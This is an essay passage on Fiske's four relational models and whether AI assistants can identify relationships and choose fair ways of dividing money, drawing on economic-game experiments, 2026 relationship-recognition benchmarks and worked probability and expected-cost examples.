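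In a Portuguese study, *The contexts and structures of relating to others* (Brito and colleagues, 2011), participants each rated ten of their own relationships on the Modes of Relationships Questionnaire and reported which groups they shared with each person. Most contexts were associated with a combination of models. Within families, people mainly combined communal sharing with authority ranking between age groups. In organisations, they mainly combined market pricing with authority ranking between age groups and between professions. Friendships mixed every model except authority ranking.

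Knowing that people are friends therefore does little to help an AI system choose a distributive norm. Suppose three friends win 300 euros in a pub quiz. If friendship excludes only authority ranking, the system can conclude that nobody should get more for being senior. It still has to choose between giving most to the friend who is short of money, giving 100 euros to each, and rewarding the one who knew all the answers. In a family, it would help to ask about ages, because a grandmother and her grandson are more likely to bring rank into a decision than two cousins who are both 30.

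### Does a cue change what people give?

In *Morals Matter in Economic Games* (2013), Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues in Munich tested whether making people think in terms of one model changes what they do with money. They compared two of Rai and Fiske's moral motives, Unity (for communal sharing) and Proportionality (for market pricing), but did not try to bring out Hierarchy or Equality.

In their main game, each player has 10 euros and is paired with an anonymous stranger. Before rolling a die, the player divides the money into a part to keep and a part to set aside for the stranger. A player who rolls 1, 2, 3 or 4 keeps the first part. A player who rolls 5 or 6 loses it and receives whatever the stranger has set aside for this case. Each euro set aside costs the player 67 cents on average and brings the stranger 33 cents. A player who cared only about money would set aside nothing.

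The researchers prompted the motives in two ways. Some players read that the study was about either common welfare and cooperative behaviour or cost-benefit optimisation on markets and individual profit. Others saw short phrases on a screen for 18 milliseconds each, supposedly too briefly to read. These included "we are family" for Unity and "I want to profit" for Proportionality.

Two of the four experiments also included a second game with the same odds and the same 10 euros, but players who lost got back what they themselves had set aside. If the motives concern relationships, they should make no difference in this game, because nobody else is involved.

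| Experiment | Type of cue | For a stranger: Unity | For a stranger: Proportionality | For oneself: Unity | For oneself: Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (75 people) | Stated purpose | €3.34 | €2.32 | | |
| 2 (45 people) | Brief phrases | €3.91 | €3.09 | | |
| 3 (about 90 people) | Stated purpose | €3.11 | €1.67 | €3.30 | €3.58 |
| 4 (about 90 people) | Brief phrases | €3.81 | €2.77 | €3.58 | €3.82 |

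Players with the Unity cue gave the stranger more in every experiment, by 82 cents to 1.44 euros. The cues made little difference to what people set aside for themselves. Unity players treated the stranger about as well as themselves, while Proportionality players gave the stranger less. The second game is the best feature of the design because it makes it unlikely that the cues simply made people more cautious about risk.

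Some players may have noticed the phrases. In the second experiment, 29% could later name at least one relevant word or phrase, and in the fourth, 62% could. Brodbeck and colleagues found no sign that noticing the words changed the result, but the effect in the fourth experiment may not have been unconscious for most players.

A bigger difficulty is that the market pricing cue, "I want to profit", is rather selfish, while market pricing need not be. The experiments may have compared generosity with selfishness, in which case we learn little from them about sharing by need and sharing by proportion. The players also hadn't earned the 10 euros or contributed to anything together, so they couldn't have divided the money in proportion to contribution.

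The cues changed how much players set aside, but did not produce the divisions one might expect from the theory. If one player wins and the other loses, setting aside 5 euros would leave them equal. Even the most generous group set aside only 3.91 on average, so a winner would have kept 6.09. Without any cue, 18 players in a preliminary experiment set aside 2.50. The Proportionality cue did not reliably change that amount in the first two experiments, so strangers in a laboratory may already be thinking in market terms, or at least of their own interest.

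Other experiments extend the evidence to rank and equality matching, but not to dividing a sum. In one that Brodbeck and colleagues describe, people considered offers to buy things they had acquired in different relationships. They treated an offer as routine if the thing came from a market relationship, but if it came from any of the other three kinds, the offer upset them and they named wildly high prices. An assistant helping a family divide a grandfather's belongings could therefore offend them by starting with resale values. In a set of five experiments by Fiddick and Cummins, people who imagined themselves in a high rank were more tolerant of subordinates who didn't do their share. This supports Fiske's view that rank brings duties as well as privileges, and it means a system should not assume that the boss wants the largest share.

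These results, together with the Swedish experiment in which a group's goal changed how its leader paid out money, make it likely that people divide things differently when they see the situation differently. They do not establish that each of the four models has its own way of dividing.

### Does the relationship change what counts as wrong?

Simpson and colleagues compared all four models, but they studied wrongness rather than money. They used the four clear examples of relationships from their preliminary study. In the first of three experiments, 93 Americans judged 24 kinds of bad behaviour, including cruelty, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect and impurity, in each of the four relationships. They rated each on a scale from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (very wrong).

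The prediction was that cruelty, disloyalty and impurity would seem worst between siblings and unfairness would seem least bad, because siblings are supposed to care for each other without tracking who owes what. Disrespect was expected to seem worst between a student and a professor. The second experiment used the same behaviour but showed each participant only one relationship, because people might exaggerate the differences when they see all four relationships together. The third used a new set of offences.

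The relationship substantially affected judgments in all three experiments, and it usually explained judgments that gender, politics, religious attendance and general moral values did not. But Simpson and colleagues describe the support for Rai and Fiske's theory as mixed. Fiske was less cautious in 1992, when he wrote of "strong and unequivocal support" for the four models from 19 studies.

Each model also had only one example, so it is hard to tell what caused the differences. A professor outranks a student, but also works for an institution, gives grades and is usually older. To find out whether authority ranking itself matters, researchers would need to test whether people judge several ranked relationships alike, such as those between a sergeant and a private or a grandmother and her grandson.

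Like the larger study of moral judgments by Earp and colleagues, the experiments did not examine how people divide things. Knowing that people disapprove of unfairness more between housemates than between siblings would suggest that an assistant should be careful when dividing a housemates' deposit, but it would not show whether the housemate with the larger bedroom should get more of it back.

### The experiment that would join the two steps

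Suppose an AI system knows only that two people are housemates. If it assumes equality matching, it agrees with 86% of the people Simpson and colleagues asked. None of these studies measured how many people who see a relationship that way would actually split a sum equally. If we assume, for illustration, that four in five would, the system would be right about both the model and the division in about 69% of cases. It would do worse with siblings, and probably worse still with spouses or colleagues.

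Researchers could measure the missing figure by having real pairs of friends, relatives and colleagues earn 60 euros together and divide it. They could choose pairs in which one person had an urgent bill of 50 euros, and arrange for the other person's work to bring in 40 of the 60. The person with the bill would get 20 euros if the pair divided by contribution, 30 if they divided equally and 50 if they divided by need. Each person would fill in the Modes of Relationships Questionnaire a week beforehand. If the answers predicted the split better than the word "friend" or "colleague" did, there would be good reason for a system to identify which model people were using. If they did not, the system could skip the models and choose the norm directly from the context.

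The researchers would have to repeat this in several countries. The questionnaire fit well in British samples, people in Munich played the games, Americans judged the offences, and Thomas warns that the infants come from a narrow range of cultures. The name-confusion studies covered more cultures, but even their Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Vai participants lived in the United States. Those studies also test whether people have the four models, and which model people choose seems to vary much more. Fiske cites interviews in which Florence Kluckhohn and Fred Strodtbeck asked people from five cultures of the American Southwest about communal, ranked and individualistic ways of doing things. The cultures differed over which way was right in any given area of life. The finding that 70% of people saw siblings as communal would therefore be a poor guide to Josip's village, where sons rank above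 daughters.

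## Can AI systems tell what relationship people are in?

An AI system could know every custom in Josip's village and still give bad advice if it thought Elena was a hired worker rather than his daughter. People who ask about money do not always say how they know each other, and a system that reads a group chat or listens to a meeting has to work it out from how they behave. Researchers published several tests of this ability in 2026. Most tested whether AI systems could give everyday labels, such as "friends" or "coworkers", and none tested whether they could tell which of Fiske's four models people were using.

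### The cues that mark each model

In principle, a system could look directly for signs of the relational model. Fiske argues that people everywhere use a different kind of sign for each of the four models.

| Model | Kind of sign | Fiske's examples | What a text message might contain (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Bodies that touch, match or share food | Drinking from one glass, dancing in rhythm | "We all ate out of the one pot" |
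| Authority ranking | Height, size, order, force | Bowing, being served first | "Let's wait until the boss has chosen" |
| Equality matching | One-for-one matching | Drawing straws, one vote each | "It's Tom's turn" |
| Market pricing | Conventional symbols, especially of ratios | Price tags, signed contracts | "She charges $40 an hour" |

Communal sharing is the most physical of the four. Fiske describes a couple who hold hands on the way to a restaurant and feed each other bits of dinner. Fiske (2025), in *Shared Surfaces, Motion, and Fear*, adds matching clothes, hair and body markings. People show authority ranking through physical dimensions, so the higher-ranked person is above, in front, bigger, earlier, louder or brighter. When Fiske asked to live in the Moose village, he lay with his forehead on the ground while the chief looked down at him from a seat. He also understood that nobody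 else there would speak to him until he had greeted the chief.

Fiske thinks people are born ready to recognise these signs. In one experiment he cites, nine-month-old infants watched cartoon blocks with faces meet and try to pass each other. They looked longer when the big block bowed and made way for the small one than when the small block did so, as if they expected the bigger block to go first. If Fiske is right, the signs should vary less between cultures than the rules about who ranks above whom. That would help an AI system in a place with unfamiliar customs. But cultures still differ in which signs they use. For example, some do not kiss, and only some mix blood to become brothers.

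A sign also proves little by itself. Fiske points out that he might have been lying lower than the chief to look at a beetle, not to show deference. A midwife who measures a newborn is not ranking it. Even taking turns can mislead, because people alternate in every conversation, and Fiske counts turns as equality matching only if an extra one creates a debt. A program that tracked who spoke when would find turns even in a conversation between a general and a private.

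Text assistants can also detect some of these signs much more easily than others. Prices, rates and contracts consist of symbols, so they appear in text, while touch and posture mostly don't. The question about splitting $1,200 contains a number and a currency sign whether it comes from sisters, flatmates or business partners. A system that counted signs would therefore lean towards market pricing whenever anyone asked it about money.

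### Guessing from film dialogue

Language models can also use anything else people say. In *Are they lovers or friends?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) present SCRIPTS, a dataset of 1,147 short dialogues (580 in English and 567 in Korean) from 60 films. They replaced the characters' names with letters and asked models to name the relationship between two of the speakers.

Because a few lines of dialogue often fit several relationships, Kim and colleagues used graded labels. Three annotators read each dialogue, named up to five relationships that it strongly suggested, and ruled out others from a list of 27. A relationship counted as "highly likely" if any annotator had named it, and as "unlikely" if at least two had ruled it out. The rest counted as "less likely".

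| Model | English: highly likely | English: unlikely | Korean: highly likely | Korean: unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 11% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 16% | 59% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 31% | 32% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 8% | 79% | 24% |

Kim and colleagues' summary of the results, about 75–80% in English and 58–69% in Korean, covers GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5, which they tested as an extra, did as well in Korean as in English, but it still produced an unlikely relationship for almost a quarter of the Korean dialogues. (Each model answered five times, and GPT-5's two Korean figures add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap.) Newer, stronger models than these now exist.

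The scoring is generous, because the average dialogue had 3.7 highly likely relationships and a model needed to name only one of them. The annotators themselves often disagreed. On average, only 27% of the labels given by either of two annotators were given by both in English, and 34% in Korean. They agreed far more about which relationships to rule out. In one dialogue, both "friends" and "coworkers" were correct. Accepting either answer is fair in a test of reading, but if the two speakers had a bonus to divide, each one's share might depend on whether they were treated as friends or as coworkers.

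Some of the mistakes would matter a lot when money is involved. In a Korean scene in which someone tries on shoes, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled a shop assistant and a customer as mother and child. An AI assistant that made this mistake might treat the shoes as a present. In an English scene, a man tells a police officer "that's my Dad" about someone else in the room, and three models labeled the man and the officer as father and son.

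Models also had trouble with people who didn't behave as their roles suggest. In another scene, a child tells a parent about being hopelessly in love with a girl. The annotators all recognised a parent and child, but models chose siblings, and GPT-4o explained that the conversation seemed too "peer-like". It was wrong about how the two were related, but it may have been right that neither was acting as the other's superior. An assistant choosing a distributive norm would need to recognise both how people are related and how they treat each other.

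The Korean mistakes are especially relevant to authority ranking, because Korean marks rank in its grammar. Speakers choose verb forms and terms of address according to status, much as the Moose use plural pronouns for a chief. In one dialogue, GPT-4o identified that two people were speaking casually, without honorifics, which is a sign of equality. But it gave more weight to the fact that one of them did what the other told him, and classified them as supervisor and subordinate. This is implausible to Korean speakers, since a subordinate would use honorifics.

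More reasoning did not reliably help. When Kim and colleagues turned on Gemini 2.5 Flash's "thinking" mode, its score rose by two points in English and fell by four in Korean, but neither change was statistically significant. Most models were less likely to give absurd answers when told how intimate, formal or hierarchical the two speakers' relationship was, but this didn't consistently help them find the best answer. Models asked to work out these qualities for themselves often got them wrong.

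Relationships are probably easier to identify in film dialogue than in ordinary talk, because screenwriters have to let the audience know who the characters are to each other. In ordinary talk, two sisters who have lived together for years have no reason to mention that they are sisters.

### A debate between three theories

*Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing relational models theory as a tool. It tested AI models on 607 unscripted conversations from Seamless Interaction, a large collection of recorded conversations between pairs of people. Of the 607, 166 were between strangers and 441 were between people who knew each other. For the 441, the models also had to name the specific relationship.

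In one method, three copies of a language model scored the conversation and then debated their scores. One copy used Fiske's four relational models, another used Clark and Mills's distinction between communal and exchange relationships, and the third used the interpersonal circumplex, which describes behaviour by agency (roughly, how much someone takes charge) and communion (how warmly they connect with others). After two rounds of criticism and revision, a judge based on the same language model chose a label.

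This debate raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy at identifying the specific relationship from 42.6% to 45.8% when the model worked from transcripts. Converting the published percentages to conversation counts shows where the improvement came from.

| Method | Friends (273) | Family (102) | Romantic partners (51) | Coworkers (15) | All (441) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini alone | 171 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 188 |
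| Debate without special roles | 160 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 177 |
| Debate between a "linguist", "sociologist" and "psychologist" | 175 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 197 |
| Debate between the three theories | 185 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 202 |
| Always answering "friends" | 273 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 273 |

GPT-5 mini got 14 more conversations right when given all three theories than it did alone, and recognised 14 more pairs of friends. With or without the theories, it recognised 2 of the 102 families. Models could also answer "siblings" or "parent and child", so some may have lost marks for being too specific. A program that always answered "friends" would have been right 62% of the time, well above every method's score.

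Guan and colleagues therefore put more weight on macro F1, a measure on which it is harder for such a program to score well. The F1 score for a label such as "family" combines two proportions: the share of conversations the model labeled "family" that really were between family members, and the share of real family conversations that it found. F1 is low if either proportion is low, so a model that finds only 2 of 102 family conversations scores about 4% for "family", even if it never uses that label wrongly. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels, so the 15 conversations between coworkers count as much in total as the 273 between friends.

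On this measure, the debate between theories raised GPT-5 mini's score from 11.3% to 12.0%, while always answering "friends" would score roughly 8%. The figures look so low partly because they equal the sum of the four labels' F1 scores divided by ten, as if six labels that never occur in the test had each scored zero. Dividing by four would give a rise from about 28% to 30%, which is still small.

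The results don't show how much of this gain, if any, is due to Fiske's four models. They were only one of three theories in the debate, and Guan and colleagues did not try the debate without them. The debate between a linguist, a sociologist and a psychologist used no named theory of relationships, yet its macro F1 was slightly higher, at 12.3%. To isolate the four models' contribution, Guan and colleagues could have removed the copy that used them, or given that copy four made-up categories to score instead. They also didn't check whether that copy's scores for communal sharing or market pricing were right, since nobody had asked the speakers.

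The gain was also inconsistent. When the audio model GPT-audio-1.5 processed the recordings, the three theories raised accuracy from 54.0% to 58.3%, but a debate without special roles raised it to 59.0%. With Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, the three theories lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 47.9%.

The 607 conversations also repeat the same pairs of people, so they provide less evidence than 607 independent conversations would. *DyShip* (Sturges, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) used the same test recordings and counted only 55 different pairs, or about 11 conversations per pair, so the 14 extra correct answers could have come from just two pairs of friends.

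People found the task hard too. Guan and colleagues asked 27 native English speakers to judge a sample of 50 conversations. They named the right relationship 29.6% of the time from transcripts alone and 31.9% when they also heard the recordings. GPT-5 mini scored 48.7% on the same transcripts, with or without the three theories. Much of its lead may come from answering "friends" more often, since its macro F1 was only about two points higher than the participants'.

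The annotators hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.17 for transcripts and 0.29 for recordings. Perhaps many of the conversations don't contain enough information to identify the relationship, in which case a better model would not help much. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 41.4%, slightly worse than GPT-5 mini, and only 25.5% at its highest reasoning setting. Stronger models have appeared since, but their skill at mathematics or programming doesn't guarantee that they do better at this task.

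### Friends or strangers?

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler judgment, whether two people have met before. It uses 20-second clips of 96 pairs from the same collection of recordings, and half of the pairs are strangers. Every pair was discussing a question like "would you rather fly or be invisible?", so the topic couldn't reveal whether they had met. Girard and colleagues gave the clips to 26 AI models and to about 90 people for each format.

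| Format | Average person | Majority vote of people | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so neither people nor models could tell friends from strangers by reading transcripts. The best transcript result, from GPT-4o mini, could be luck, and the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat chance with sound, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so with both sound and video. The gaps between the best model and the majority vote are too small to be reliable with only 96 pairs.

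The transcripts are an extreme case because Girard and colleagues deliberately removed the most useful evidence. Someone who writes to an assistant about money will probably mention rent, a wedding or "Mum". But the result suggests that a text assistant has to rely on such facts, and that how people write to each other may not be enough.

People and models also made different mistakes. In the video test, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified 44 of the 48 pairs of strangers but only 20 of the 48 pairs who knew each other. The human majority was about equally accurate on both groups. An assistant that also tends to mistake acquaintances for strangers might recommend receipts and a written agreement to old friends, who could find this insulting. This tendency would be difficult to correct for because it differs between models. Voxtral, an audio model, said that all 96 pairs knew each other.

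A specialised system can do much better than a general one. Sturges and colleagues trained small classifiers on about 580 hours of conversations from the same collection, using only the sound, not the words. The best one correctly distinguished strangers from people who knew each other in 87.8% of the 607 test conversations. Always answering "they know each other" would have been right in 72.7%. The comparison with language models is not quite fair, because the classifier was trained for this exact task and was given whole conversations.

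The classifiers also had to recognise relatives. The most accurate single one scored 85.2%, but always answering "not related" would score 83%, because relatives took part in only about 17% of the conversations. Its macro F1 is more encouraging, at 74% compared with 45% for that constant answer. Still, it is unclear which cues the classifiers use. Features designed to identify individual speakers were the worst at telling friends from strangers but were good at ranking pairs by how likely they were to be related, perhaps because relatives have similar voices. If that is the reason, a system could correctly identify two estranged brothers as related without providing any information about how they would share an inheritance.

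### Scoring how people treat each other

*PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoids labels because the same label can cover opposite relationships. Its example is two videos of a parent and child, one warm and cooperative, the other tense and hostile. Models watch a video and score the relationship from −2 to +2 on six dimensions: Wish's four, such as equality and intensity, plus pleasantness and permanence. They separately score how each person sees the other. For example, a father may think he and his adult daughter are equals, while she still feels that he gives the orders.

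The test has 121 videos from an existing collection and 70 from YouTube. With five possible scores, guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-5 got 57% right on the first set and 59% on the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48% and 55%, and Qwen3-VL 32B, the best open model in the main comparison, got 35% and 41%.

GPT-5's lead is suspect, however, because GPT-5 wrote the first draft of the answer key. Zhang and colleagues had it score every video, then reviewed the scores and changed 25.3%. About three quarters of the answer key is still GPT-5's work. The reviewers may also have accepted some doubtful scores because they saw GPT-5's answer before forming their own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that high agreement with independent human scores on 35 videos isn't enough to rule out bias.

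GPT-5 supplied about 75% of the answers in the key, yet it matched fewer than 60% of the key when tested. It apparently scored many of the same relationships differently the second time, perhaps because the first prompt included extra evidence and detailed guidelines. Such scores are a risky basis for dividing money because they may change when someone rewrites the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models rely only on words such as "father" or "boss". When they removed these words from the transcripts, Qwen3-VL's accuracy without video fell from 31% to 29% on the first set and from 38% to 34% on the second. So the model also used other evidence, but with limited success.

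### Couples that models overlook

Names can distort a system's guess even when the conversation stays the same. Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024), in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral film dialogues between a man and a woman, with the characters' names replaced. The models recognised a romance less often when both names belonged to the same gender, and least often when both were men's names.

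The models also recognised fewer romances when one of the names was Asian. The reason may have been gender more than race. Sancheti and colleagues found that Llama 2's internal representations of Asian names contained almost no information about gender, so the model may not have treated these pairs as a man and a woman. The researchers found no strong evidence of bias against interracial couples as such.

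Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have made similar assumptions in other tasks. In *ProText* (2026), GPT and Gemini models rewrote short texts. In one, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", which a GPT model changed to "her husband". In another, someone writes that Emma has broken up with them, and a Gemini model called Emma "his partner". These errors and other mishandling of gender-neutral text made up only 2.2% of the data. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse asked six models that run on a user's own computer to choose between two names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, gender influenced the choice more than age, popularity or race did.

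Neither of these studies asked models to identify a relationship, so it is unclear whether today's best models still overlook same-sex couples. SCRIPTS can't be used to test this either, because Kim and colleagues removed the names. Overlooking a couple matters when an assistant is asked how to divide something. Suppose Daniel and Marcus share a flat and ask how to split this month's bills after Marcus has lost his job. An assistant that assumes they are flatmates will probably suggest half each. If they are married, it would be more natural for Daniel to pay most of the bills until Marcus finds work.

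### A label does not fix a relational model

Labelling a relationship correctly would not be enough to identify which relational model people were using. For example, *SocialArena* sorts everyday relationships under Fiske's models, with "CEO/employee" under authority ranking but "employer/employee" under market pricing. It also puts roommates under communal sharing, whereas most of the people Simpson and colleagues asked chose equality matching for housemates. A system that applied communal sharing to roommates would divide a returned deposit by need, while one that applied equality matching would divide it equally.

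Friends are supposed to be close, equal and informal, but more than 40% of the friendships in the SCRIPTS film dialogues departed from this pattern in some respect. Labels also fit people better in some situations than in others. Kim and colleagues compared their annotations with labels assigned to the characters for a whole film and found that 19% of those labels were irrelevant to the particular dialogue. For example, a father who coaches his son's football team may act only as a coach during training. He might hand out places in the team by merit but pocket money by need.

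These tests are harder than an assistant's real work in one way, because users often supply the label themselves. Someone who writes "my flatmate and I" has already given the answer that most of the tests ask for. The assistant still needs to know how these particular flatmates deal with each other, and Fiske's cues may be more useful for that than for choosing the label. One pair might mention whose turn it is to buy milk, while another might cook together every evening and never have discussed the cost.

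Researchers could test this by recording conversations between 50 pairs of flatmates and having each person fill in the Modes of Relationships Questionnaire about the other. An AI model would read or hear the conversations and predict the answers. Because all the pairs are flatmates, the model could not do well just by recognising that they live together. It would have to distinguish flatmates who keep count of what they owe each other from those who don't.

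## Ambiguous and mixed relationships

Nadia and Piotr share a flat and ask an AI assistant how to split 300 euros. Their message doesn't show whether they keep strict count of what they owe each other or share whatever they have, so their relationship is ambiguous. It would be mixed if they did both, for example by eating from one fridge without counting, taking turns cleaning the bathroom, and paying rent according to the size of their rooms. A mixed relationship can be clear to the people in it.

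A system could easily confuse ambiguity with mixture, because it might record both in the same way. "Equality matching 0.5, communal sharing 0.5" could mean that the flatmates are equally likely to be using either model, or that they use each for half of what they do. More evidence should push the numbers towards 0 and 1 if they are probabilities, but will leave them unchanged if they describe a mixture. With a mixture, the system has to determine which half of the relationship the 300 euros belongs to.

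### Relationships that use several models

Fiske thinks relationships rarely use only one model. With the psychologist Philip Tetlock, he studied what happens when the models conflict. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) describes an ambassador at a colleague's dinner. She owes her host an invitation in return (equality matching). She sits according to seniority and may not leave before the president does (authority ranking). Her host paid market prices for the food and staff (market pricing), but she can eat as much as she likes (communal sharing). Custom assigns each model to a different part of the evening, so nobody feels torn between them. The ambassador would embarrass everyone if she argued that she owed no return invitation because she had only had crackers and water.

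Nadia and Piotr also use different models for different parts of their household. Her room is 15 square metres and his is 10, so she pays 600 euros of the 1,000-euro rent and he pays 400. It would be a mistake to split the milk by that ratio, or to expect Nadia to clean the bathroom three times for every two times Piotr does.

In *A generic model of dyadic social relationships*, Favre and Sornette describe such combinations action by action. They call a relationship composite if it contains more than one type of interaction. One of their examples is a friendship that uses all four models.

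| What the friends do | Pattern | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Lend each other tapes and records | Either lends, in no fixed order | Communal sharing |
| Work on a task that one of them knows well | The expert directs and the other obeys | Authority ranking |
| Pay for petrol on a trip | Both pay the same | Equality matching |
| Sell a bicycle | Money for goods, and either could be the seller | Market pricing |

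This notation suits an AI system because the system doesn't have to label the friendship as a whole. For a question about petrol money, it can use the row about petrol. But if the friends win 500 euros in a raffle, no row covers the winnings, and the system has to guess.

One model can also operate inside another. Bolender's entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who makes children take turns, which is equality matching inside authority ranking. When voters elect a leader, authority ranking is inside equality matching. The order affects who can change a division. If a café owner has told the staff to split their tips equally, only the owner can change the rule. If the staff voted to let the head waiter share out the tips, they can vote again. The payments could look the same in both cafés, because the head waiter might also choose equal shares.

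Fiske later extended the theory to metarelational models, which are combinations in which one relationship requires or rules out another. He describes six elementary kinds, each involving two or three people (Favre and Sornette, 2016, *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings*). A job, for example, typically combines authority ranking with market pricing between two people. Among three people, a parent's relationships with two children can require or forbid a certain relationship between the children. Suppose a father lends his car to his son and daughter without keeping count. If the son charged his sister for a lift in it, their father would probably object, even if she was happy to pay. An AI system that considered only the brother and sister would treat the lift as an ordinary sale.

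A relationship that seems to mix models may be changing from one to another. The notation in *A generic model of dyadic social relationships* allows two people to take turns doing a favour while also trading that favour for something else. Favre and Sornette find this combination odd and suggest that such a relationship may be in transition. They recommend analysing different periods separately. Fiske and Tetlock think that personal relationships tend to move from market pricing through equality matching to communal sharing, and reverse that order when they break down. If a couple shared everything until June and have kept receipts since, their records for the whole year would look like a mixture, but their behaviour since June is probably a better guide to how they now want to divide their furniture.

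### Splitting the problem by item

When people use different models for different things, a system can divide each thing separately. Take Ana, Ben and Chloe, who worked 60, 30 and 10 hours and have 1,200 euros to divide. Suppose 900 euros is a fee for the work and 300 is a prize they won as a team. Dividing the fee by hours gives them 540, 270 and 90 euros, and dividing the prize equally adds 100 each. No single model produces the resulting totals of 640, 370 and 190 euros, but each part of them follows from the model used for the fee or the prize.

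Fiske and Tetlock recommend something similar for public decisions, with a different model for each part of the problem. For example, a commission on organ transplants might appeal for donations as gifts of life, use a cost-benefit threshold to decide which patients are eligible, and then hold a lottery among those patients.

This stops working when someone wants a single balance at the end. Fiske and Tetlock imagine that you owe a neighbour three car-pool rides, she owes you two evenings of babysitting, and you are moving away tomorrow. Both debts belong to equality matching, but people have no accepted rate for exchanging rides for evenings. An AI assistant could price a ride at 5 euros and an evening at 30, and work out that the neighbour owes you 45. The arithmetic would be right, but the assistant would be applying market pricing to a friendly exchange of favours.

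### Giving each model a probability

When nobody can tell which model governs an item, splitting by item doesn't help, but a system can assign each model a probability given the context. The probabilities must add up to 1, and a real system should reserve some probability for null and asocial interactions. Like the graded labels in SCRIPTS, these probabilities keep several possibilities open.

All the numbers in the examples that follow are illustrative. Suppose Ana says that she, Ben and Chloe are friends. The system starts with a probability of 0.6 for communal sharing, 0.3 for equality matching and 0.1 for market pricing. Ana then mentions who paid for dinner last time. Suppose people mention who paid in 15% of conversations about communal relationships, 50% of those about equality matching and 60% of those about market pricing. Multiplying each starting probability by its percentage gives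 0.09, 0.15 and 0.06. These add up to 0.30, and dividing each by that total gives 0.3 for communal sharing, 0.5 for equality matching and 0.2 for market pricing. This calculation is Bayes' rule, and it makes equality matching the most likely model after a single remark.

The percentages are the hard part. A designer would have to estimate them from conversations between people whose relational models were already known.

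### Why not take the average?

Once a system has a probability for each model, it could use the probabilities as weights to average the payments. Ana would get 400 euros under equality matching, 200 under communal sharing and 720 under market pricing, so her weighted average is 200 + 60 + 144 = 404 euros. The same calculation gives Ben 362 and Chloe 434.

This division is wrong whichever model applies. If the three friends want equal shares, Ben is getting 38 euros too little. If they go by need, Chloe is 266 euros short. If they go by hours, Chloe is getting more than Ana for a sixth of the work.

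In this case, averaging protects people hardly any better than an equal split. With 400 euros each, Chloe would be 300 euros short if need was the norm, and Ana 320 short if hours were. The average reduces those shortfalls only to 266 and 316, and it gives up the equal split's one advantage, that anybody can see the reason for it. The argument for averaging is that it minimises the expected squared error, so it would be the best guess if all that mattered were the distance in euros between the suggested shares and the right ones, and large errors counted for much more than small ones.

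Averaging would also be foreign to some of the people Fiske studied. Fiske and Tetlock report that Moose kin use authority ranking to decide when to plant and which field to work, and communal sharing to organise the labour, but don't blend the two into a compromise. People elsewhere do split the difference when they negotiate, but their agreement to the result is a reason to accept it. An assistant that averages on its own doesn't have that agreement to justify the result.

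### Choosing by expected cost

A system could instead pick the most probable model and apply it properly, which would be sensible if all mistakes were equally bad. Suppose market pricing has a probability of 0.55 and communal sharing 0.45. Wrongly putting a price on a communal relationship causes 10 units of offence and damage, while wrongly treating a market relationship as communal causes 4.

| Suggestion | Cost if they use market pricing (0.55) | Cost if they use communal sharing (0.45) | Expected cost |
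|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by hours | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Divide by need | 4 | 0 | 2.2 |

The system should suggest dividing by need, even though market pricing is more likely. With these penalties for error, it should suggest dividing by hours only if the probability of market pricing is above 10/14, or about 71%. The penalties can be fairly rough when the probabilities are this close, because dividing by need would still be better if the penalty for wrongly pricing a communal relationship were anything above about 4.9.

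The idea that some mistakes are worse than others comes from a hypothesis of Fiske and Tetlock. They propose that people in most cultures value communal sharing most, followed by authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing, and object more to a move down this order than to a move up. On this view, people would object most to a move from communal sharing to market pricing. A mother who asked her sick child to sign a contract for nursing at $30 an hour would be repudiating her love for the child, whereas someone who treats a customer like family may just seem nice.

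Some of their best examples come from outside the West. The Moose commend buying a sheep as a funeral offering, but those who receive the animals must not sell them. When one man sold his, everyone feared that he would be punished, perhaps with death. The Tiv of Nigeria respected a man who traded food for cattle or brass rods, and scorned one who did the reverse.

The experimental support is weaker. In pilot research that Fiske and Tetlock describe, people considered applying market rules to body organs, adoption and the rights of citizens. They judged the decision-makers immoral and irrational, felt anger and disgust, and wanted to keep away from them. But the research compared these reactions only with reactions to market rules for ordinary things such as housing and books, so it doesn't show how much people would mind the opposite mistake. It also tested much more serious cases, such as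 selling organs, than a suggestion about 1,200 euros.

Fiske and Tetlock don't put numbers on the asymmetry either. They leave open whether the distances between the models can be measured or only ranked. If they can only be ranked, "10" and "4" mean only that one mistake is worse than the other, and a system can't multiply them by probabilities. The order of the models also varies. Fiske and Tetlock suggest that equality matching sometimes ranks above communal sharing in Melanesia, and they report that libertarians are less offended than others by proposals to buy and sell votes or organs.

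A wrong choice of norm can lose people money as well as offend them. If the three friends had really agreed to go by hours, dividing by need would take 520 euros from Ana and 60 from Ben and give them to Chloe. A rule that leans towards communal sharing is also easy to exploit. At a threshold of 71%, Chloe would only have to make it plausible that the three are like family, without showing that they probably are.

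### Asking first

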